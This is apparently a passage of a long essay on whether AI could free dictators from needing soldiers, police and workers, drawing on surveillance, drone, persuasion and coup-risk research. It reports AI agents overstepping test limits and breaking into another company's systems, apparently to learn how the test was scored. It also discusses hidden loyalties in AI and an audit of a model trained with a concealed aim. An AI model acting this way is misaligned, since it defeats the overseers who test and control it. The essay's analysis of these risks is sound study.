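Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, that AI could remove this dependence. They note that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. These people retain some power because they can withhold their help. If AI systems and robots that obeyed one person could do these jobs, that person would no longer need other people's cooperation.

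Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They stress that this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. They name three dangers.

The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to the person at the top. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he can give a respectable reason for wanting military AI to follow his orders. The second is hidden loyalty, when a system appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. The third is exclusive access, when a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else, so courts, legislatures and rival companies cannot check what they do.

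The weakest step in the argument is from machines that can replace people to machines that obey only one person. Forethought concedes that this would not happen by default, because armies and legislatures would press for systems that also follow the law. It still expects trouble, because law, instructions and ethics often conflict, and nobody has worked out what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities each call the other's orders illegal. Governments may also deploy systems in a war or an emergency before anyone has settled such questions. Both reasons seem sound. Governments can act fast in an emergency; Hitler's, for example, issued the Reichstag Fire Decree the day after the fire.

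A forum essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, argues that gunpowder gave an advantage to states that could fill mass armies with willing citizens, and that popular government spread partly because rulers needed those citizens. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and states could then build military strength without popular support.

Readers raised good objections to the essay. One pointed out that pikemen and longbowmen had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. Another argued that the hard part of holding territory is getting its people to accept the government, and that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. A defender of the essay answered that popular acceptance will matter less once robots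 also do the mining and manufacturing.

The disagreement is over how much a ruler still needs from his subjects and how many of them he is willing to kill. As long as their work pays for his state, killing or expelling them ruins him. If machines produced most of his income, only his scruples and the fear of foreign intervention would restrain him.

### Watching people

The work of Bangladesh's security forces in 2024 divides into three tasks, and AI has progressed much further on some than on others. The staff numbers in the first two rows come from OHCHR and cover only military intelligence, one of several agencies involved.

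| Task | People used in Bangladesh | What AI can do now | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | About 1,010 staff collecting information | Match faces and search messages on a large scale | Installing equipment and obtaining data |
| Deciding whom to act against | About 1,140 staff managing and passing on intelligence | Summarise files and rank suspects | Checking names and approving arrests |
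| Using physical force | Police, paramilitaries and 27,000 soldiers | Guide some drones to targets that a person has picked | Arresting, searching, guarding and holding streets |

The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined 9,267 episodes of unrest from a news database, covering 2014 to 2020, with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

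It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore show more protests in places with more cameras. To get around this, Beraja and his colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is beyond officials' control. Suppose fine weather normally brings ten extra protests to each of two cities. If one city then buys facial recognition and the next fine spell brings it only six extra protests, while the other still has ten, the purchase has probably prevented four. The researchers found that weather favouring protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested more in the technology.

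The result fits Kuran's model of revolt, in which a ruler mainly has to deter the first one or two people. In the hypothetical town of ten, the angriest resident protests alone if he expects a punishment of no more than 10 units. If the penalty is 12 units and the police can identify five in six lone protesters, the expected punishment is 10 and he goes out. If cameras identify every lone protester, the expected punishment rises to 12 without more police or a harsher penalty. He then stays at home, and people angered by a later provocation have nobody already on the street to join.

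The study has limits, which its authors partly acknowledge. They could not measure the cameras' effect directly, and a city that bought facial recognition may have improved its policing in other ways at the same time. News reports also leave out protests that censors hide. The data mostly concern local disputes, and cameras seem less effective against large crowds. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, though the police later traced many of them through their phones and faces.

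Hungary was a milder example in 2025. A law passed that March let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Budapest Pride marchers defied a ban on their march that June, and in July the police announced that they would not fine the marchers. Software could have identified many of them, but somebody would still have had to decide to punish a large crowd and accept the political consequences.

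### Deciding whom to act against

An agency that watches everyone collects far more than its staff can read, so AI may save even more labour in reading the material than in collecting it. Stalin's officers relied on denunciations and quotas because they could not tell who was dangerous. In Gregory and his colleagues' model, a ruler who can identify dangerous people more accurately has to remove fewer people.

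Even good software makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 1,000 are organising against the ruler, and software correctly classifies 99% of the organisers and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers but also 9,990 other people, so about ten in every eleven people flagged are harmless. The ruler can either pay officers to check almost 11,000 cases or arrest everyone flagged.

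Chinese officials in the Xinjiang region came close to the second choice. The *China Cables* (2019), police records published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describe a data platform that flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Outsiders cannot check how accurate the platform's flags were, but it plainly let officials find people to detain faster than informers could have denounced them, although guards and police were still needed to hold them.

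Language models can now do some of the reading. According to PJ Media's summary of US federal court records, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The requests show that officials were already giving a model work that analysts used to do.

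Punishments that need no physical force once an agency has picked its targets look like the easiest coercive work to automate. The Nazis in Northeim had to get employers, landlords and welfare officials to act against Social Democrats one by one. In China, people blacklisted by a court for defying its judgments already cannot buy plane tickets. A government that controls payments, travel and benefits electronically could apply such penalties to thousands of people at once, without relying on clerks who might object or ignore the order.

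### Using physical force

Machines are much better at killing than at policing. In the war in Ukraine, both sides use drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target selected by a pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that automatic guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, largely because drones could still reach their targets when jamming cut off the pilot's control. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People operated the machines remotely, so the brigade still needed soldiers but exposed them to less danger.

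A ruler facing a crowd needs agents who can pull people out of a march, search flats, guard prisoners and stand at a roadblock all night without starting a massacre. Robots can do hardly any of this reliably. A ruler who relied on today's armed drones against protesters would mostly have to choose between killing people and leaving them alone, and mass killing is the kind of force most likely to bring out more protesters or split the regime.

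Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely without a human, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The company has an interest in looking responsible, but it risked losing government business by making this argument. Unreliability would not necessarily stop a dictator from using the models, however. A ruler who wants to clear a crowd from a square may care much less about whom the weapons hit than an army that fears hitting its own troops.

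### Owners, mechanics and disobedient machines

Machines that never refuse orders still need people to run and supply them, and those people can refuse. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small drones need far fewer people each, but armies lose them quickly, and replacing them takes factories, imported chips and a steady supply of batteries. A foreign government could cut off the chips, and mechanics could stop work.

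Technicians and suppliers may be less likely to refuse than Bangladesh's soldiers were. The soldiers were standing in the streets when they became uneasy, whereas a technician who charges batteries in a depot may never see a protester, and a supplier abroad may not know how the ruler uses the parts. The need for maintenance is a strong objection to the idea that one person could rule entirely alone, but a weaker objection to the idea that a ruler could replace the 27,000 soldiers with a few thousand well-paid technicians.

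A ruler's dependence on the people who run his AI also creates new rivals. Generals can threaten a ruler because they command the weapons, and a company or official that controls the weapons' software could do the same. He might respond as rulers have responded to generals, by dividing the work, having suppliers watch each other and putting relatives in charge. Egorov and Sonin's argument about incompetent advisers would then apply to his engineers. He would have fewer people to watch and pay, perhaps dozens instead of thousands, but any one of them could do him more harm. This is mostly bad for the public. In Bangladesh, hundreds of officers had a chance to tell their chief that they would not shoot. A few dozen engineers chosen for loyalty are less likely to include enough people who would refuse.

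There is also reason to doubt that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, will do what their operators want. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

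A ruler could not safely hand policing over to systems like these now, but their disobedience protects the public less than a soldier's conscience can. The Bangladeshi officers refused because they thought the order was wrong, and their refusal saved lives. OpenAI's agents overstepped their limits while pursuing a task, and an armed system that did the same might hurt more people than its operator intended. Developers are also working hard, for good reasons, to make their systems more controllable, and if they succeed, rulers will be able to rely on them too.

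### Machines that refuse, and auditors who check

The most direct restraint would be to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and not to take part in coups, publish the rules they train them on, and have several independent groups test whether the systems follow those rules. It also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials.

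A machine trained only to obey the law would have given little protection in some of the cases described earlier. The Reichstag Fire Decree made it lawful to hold Communists without trial, and Russia's parliament made criticism of the war a crime within days of the invasion. Such a machine would have enforced both. Forethought recognises part of this problem, noting that some dangerous acts are legal and need separate prohibitions. But the more a machine relies on its own judgement of right and wrong, the less willing commanders will be to use it, and the more its safety depends on whoever taught it that judgement.

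Davidson and his co-authors also want audits for hidden loyalties, because rules do little good if a system only pretends to follow them. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried out the idea in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only exchange messages with the model and could not examine its inner workings or training data. The experiment covered one model with one fairly harmless aim, and the model's makers did not try their hardest to fool the auditors. Still, the result supports the recommendation that auditors get deep access, which companies may be reluctant to give.

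Buying from several independent suppliers would make a hidden loyalty less dangerous, because a loyalty planted in one company's systems would not extend to the rest, and each company's systems could monitor the others. Rulers have long divided their forces to prevent coups, which also makes those forces worse at controlling crowds. If the forces were automated, citizens might welcome both the lower risk of a coup and the weaker crowd control. Dividing supply offers no protection if one company is so far ahead that nobody else can supply equivalent systems or check its own. Having several suppliers also means that a government refused by one can turn to another.

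Laws can limit automated policing more directly. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. Such a ban helps while courts can enforce it, but a ruler who controls the courts can ignore it or have it repealed. Even then, he may find it harder to build a system from nothing than to turn an existing one to a new use. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards. But it argues that he could not remove some of them alone, and that others would be harder to drop if they worked efficiently and people were convinced they were needed. It adds that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

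### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States tested one of these restraints in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using emergency production powers to compel the company to provide its technology. Days later, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts, President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using its products in defence work.

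Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that designating the company a supply-chain risk was illegal retaliation for its criticism of the government. The law in her case defined such a risk narrowly, as an adversary who might sabotage government systems. She found that Anthropic had no secret access to the models the military was using, and rejected the government's argument that it could retain such access.

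On 25 September a federal appeals court, with one judge dissenting, upheld a parallel designation made under a second law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That law covers anyone able to deny or disrupt a system's operation, so the department did not have to show bad intent. According to PJ Media, the majority accepted the department's concern that software with built-in limits might fail during a lawful mission. Lin's order seems to remain in force for the designation she reviewed.

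Both sides have a serious argument. A commander who relies on software needs to know that it will work, and an elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding how the armed forces may operate. But a government that can punish a supplier for refusing to help with mass surveillance has removed a check much like the one that worked against Hasina, even if machines have not yet replaced any soldiers.

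The case also weakens the hope that contracts between companies and governments will provide much of the restraint, an approach Forethought had called particularly promising. Lin ruled for Anthropic but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so her decision protects the company from punishment without preserving the limits it wanted. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia argues that Congress has failed to pass safeguards, which leaves Americans' protection from mass surveillance to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

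## AI persuasion, and how much coercion would remain

A ruler whose machines cannot yet control the streets could use AI to persuade people that he deserves to rule, so that they don't gather there against him. Nazi radio broadcast the same speech to every listener, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections while talking to millions at once. Experiments since 2025 have found that such conversations change opinions more than political advertising does. Most of the change wears off within months, though, and nobody has tested whether it would survive the kind of shock that brought down Bashar al-Assad or Orbán.

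### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or as a sport, using almost 7,000 participants. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

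| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI slowed to human speed | About 10 points |
| AI at full speed | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, they trained against the AI that had beaten them and lost again. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as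 well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a ruler with a bad record could use the same method.

AI also did better at raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity.

The advantage may be hard for one ruler to keep to himself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. An opposition group could use the same method to persuade people,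 if the ruler did not block its chatbot.

When the researchers gave models details of a person's views and background, persuasion improved by less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A surveillance file therefore seems much more useful to a ruler for finding opponents than for converting them.

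Opinions of well-known leaders also change less than opinions of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate the AI favoured rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, opinions shifted by at least ten points. Russians have had a quarter of a century to form opinions of Putin, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much a chatbot could raise his support.

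### From a changed opinion to loyalty in a crisis

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people they had tried to persuade five to ten months earlier. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving.

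In the 2025 study, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, but a ruler could repeat the conversations. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, and if each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the total survives each month, monthly conversations would eventually keep people between about 7 and 17 points more favourable than they would otherwise be. Talking to 40 million adults for 14 minutes a month would take about 58,000 full-time canvassers, whereas AI could do it with a small staff. The ability to repeat conversations may therefore help a ruler more than making each one more persuasive, but he would still have to get people to take part, which the researchers did by paying them.

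He would also need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with a petition, while the signatures it gained came mainly from people who already agreed.

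A ruler with a large following might therefore use AI to bring it onto the streets, as Chávez's supporters came out in Caracas in 2002, while an unpopular ruler would have few people to call. Supporters might still stay home, because people who defend a ruler during a coup may get shot, whereas signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries no danger. In the reviews published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, referees raised a milder version of this doubt about Lin's election experiment. One noted that the study measured no real behaviour, such as turnout, and another that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 on the scale has conceded very little.

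Sincere belief might not have held Bashar's army together either, since even a soldier who admired him had reason to flee once the rest of his unit did. People can also check some claims against their own lives. Hungarians knew what inflation had done to their wages, and Orbán's propaganda, some of it made with AI, could not convince them otherwise.

All these experiments took place in countries where participants could safely disagree. In a dictatorship, people who suspected that the government was reading their chats would have good reason to pretend that the chatbot had convinced them. The ruler would then receive reports of great success, and would again face the dictator's dilemma that Wintrobe described. If the government secretly read what people told a chatbot they trusted, it might learn more until a few arrests made them careful, as happened among drinkers in Augsburg's pubs under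 Hitler.

### State influence over what chatbots say

A government may be able to influence people through chatbots it doesn't run, because language models learn from text on the web and states produce a lot of that text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of training text matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.6 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia.

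To see whether such text matters, they trained an open model further on it. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. They then asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in two languages. Human judges, who did not know which language each answer came from, found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons.

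These percentages measure how often an answer was more favourable, but not how much more. The experiment with extra training is good evidence that state media can change a model. The evidence about commercial models is weaker, because censorship could produce the same difference by keeping critics off the Chinese-language web. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but this is only a correlation. Speakers of small languages are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur, the language of many of the people China detained in Xinjiang.

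Governments can also influence what a model refuses to do. China requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Models from Chinese developers refused far more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to express a political opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

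Studies of Chinese internet censorship had already found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together. This fits Kuran's model, in which a widely disliked ruler can survive as long as nobody acts on that dislike first. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether regulation caused the refusals, since Chinese models also differ in their training data and design, and the strictest models were not the hardest to trick. Still, an unpopular ruler could benefit more from a chatbot that refuses to help draft an invitation to a march than from one that praises him.

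### Gaining control without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also argues that power could concentrate gradually, without soldiers seizing anything. She makes this case in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Governments now have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and may rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please the companies. Elections might continue but matter less, because technology would change the country faster than voters could respond.

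Voters might also stop understanding what was happening. Companies and officials could keep their most capable systems secret, and people might come to rely on AI advisers that favoured their makers. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, which by 2032 holds three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security and its AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, citizens' chatbots tell them that the merger serves the nation, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take control, but they already get the decisions they want.

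Orbán also entrenched himself without violence, but a defector from his circle and a stagnant economy brought him down. Neither would harm Apex as much. An insider's accusations would reach the public through AI advisers that Apex or its partner controlled, and in Hadshar's story the economy has tripled, so people have less to complain about.

The scenario depends on nearly every source of information leaning the same way. Rival companies, foreign models and small models running on people's own computers could all contradict Apex, and in the persuasion experiments nobody argued the other side. Hadshar accepts that AI may be less powerful than she fears, that companies might not gain a lasting lead, and that voters, journalists and people who hold power today would resist. Her economic argument seems stronger than her argument about persuasion, because a government that depends on one company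 for its revenue has reason to obey it even if every voter understands what is happening.

### Ruling people whose work is not needed

Stalin fought the peasants because he needed their grain. A ruler whose machines supplied his food, income and soldiers would lose nothing if his subjects went on strike. He would not need them to love or fear him, as long as they stayed away from his power stations, data centres and home. 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would lose their force. It adds that a ruler who was certain of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, although spite or fanaticism might still lead him to do so.

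Keeping people away takes coercion too. Power lines and water pipes run for thousands of kilometres through places where people live, and people leave them alone partly because they fear punishment. But forbidding people to do something takes fewer agents than forcing them to do it. The few guards who can keep a thousand people out of a data centre could not make those people farm well. The ruler would therefore still need some fear, though less than Stalin did.

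Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, provide a rough historical test. Few of their citizens produce the oil, so if the argument is right, their rulers should spend little on winning people over or frightening them. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in housing, pay and benefits. He also announced 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. His government banned demonstrations, and senior clerics declared them un-Islamic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found some evidence that oil-rich governments both buy off their citizens and build up their security forces.

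These rulers spend the money because discontented citizens can help a rival, and oil makes the ruler's office well worth taking. Defenders of the argument can answer that oil states still need human soldiers and workers, whereas a fully automated state would not. Qatar weakens this answer somewhat, because foreigners make up close to nine in ten of its residents and do most of the work, yet the state gives its citizens secure jobs and free health care. But Qatar can easily afford these benefits, since it has only a few hundred thousand citizens and a great deal of gas.

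Equatorial Guinea is a grimmer example. Teodoro Obiang, who took power there in 1979, grew rich on oil from the 1990s while most of his people stayed poor. He still employed Moroccan bodyguards, and in 2003 state radio compared him to God. A ruler who no longer needed his people's work might likewise cut their welfare long before he gave up his guards or his personality cult.

Some rulers want more than safety. Wintrobe's "totalitarian" ruler seeks power over people for its own sake, and Stalin ordered the mass operations of 1937 when he was already secure. Full automation would remove one reason for coercion, but such a ruler would still have others.

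### An estimate for a country of 50 million

Staffing ratios from the historical cases allow a rough estimate of how many people a ruler would need in a country of 50 million, depending on whether the public supports him, pretends to, or openly opposes him. Daily control means watching, arresting and guarding people for political reasons. The crisis reserve is the extra force he could call on within days.

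| Public attitude | Agents for daily control | Crisis reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Real support | 5,600, the Gestapo's ratio in 1937 (one per 9,000 people) | 8,000, the ratio of the troops who rescued Chávez in 2002 (one per 6,250) |
| Feigned support | 195,000, the ratio of Syria's intelligence agencies (one per 257) | 227,000, the ratio of Maduro's troops and guardsmen (one per 220) |
| Open hostility | 387,000, the Syrian ratio plus that of the soldiers Mao used to run civilian life (one per 260) | 327,000, which brings the total to Bashar al-Assad's ratio in 2011 (one per 70) |

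The figure for Chávez assumes that about 4,000 paratroopers and palace guards saved him in a country of 25 million. The total for open hostility is a minimum, because Bashar had that many agents and still needed foreign help. None of the figures allows for differences in weapons, roads or terrain.

AI would replace some of these people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI already greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. For the estimate, suppose that seven in ten secret police and intelligence staff watch people or read files, while the rest arrest and guard people, and that soldiers only use physical force. Suppose also that when AI takes over one of these kinds of work, it does nine-tenths of it and needs one technician or supervisor for every 20 jobs it replaces.

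| Public attitude | People needed without AI | If AI does most of the watching | If AI also does most of the physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 14,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Feigned support | 422,000 | 305,000 | 61,000 |
| Open hostility | 714,000 | 598,000 | 104,000 |

Each figure is roughly the number of people who would have to obey the ruler's orders. He could lose some of them, as Bashar did for years, but not most of them at once. Under feigned support, AI used only for surveillance would reduce the number by a little over a quarter, because most of the agents are there to use force. AI that could also police the streets would reduce it by 85 per cent.

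For an unpopular ruler, the result depends most on the share of physical force that machines can handle. If they did half of it instead of nine-tenths, a ruler with feigned support would need 170,000 people instead of 61,000, and if they did none, he would need 305,000. The other assumptions matter less. If one technician were needed for every five jobs replaced, the 61,000 would rise to 118,000. Using Stalin's ratio of security officers instead of Syria's would lower the 422,000 needed without AI to 235,000. If five in ten intelligence staff watched people, the 305,000 would rise only to 339,000, and if nine in ten did, it would fall only to 272,000.

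For a popular ruler, the result depends most on how one counts part-time helpers. The Gestapo's ratio leaves out block wardens. At the 1939 ratio of one warden for every 40 people, this country would have 1.25 million of them. If each did a tenth of a full-time job, they would add the equivalent of 125,000 agents, raising the total from 14,000 to 139,000. Much of the apparent reduction in agents would then come from supporters doing the work unpaid. That work is mostly watching people, which AI does well.

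A reserve of only 8,000 would also be risky for a popular ruler, because his support could collapse in months and building a large force takes years. If he kept a reserve as large as Maduro's as a precaution, he would need about 233,000 people, more than half as many as a ruler whom people only pretended to support.

By this estimate, persuasion would also become less valuable to a ruler as machines got better at using force. Without AI, he would need about 408,000 fewer people if feigned support became real. If AI did nine-tenths of both the surveillance and the force, the same change would reduce the number he needs by only 59,000, and he might decide that persuasion was not worth the effort. With today's AI, which can do very little physical policing, a ruler whose public support was feigned would still need about 286,000 people willing to use force for him.
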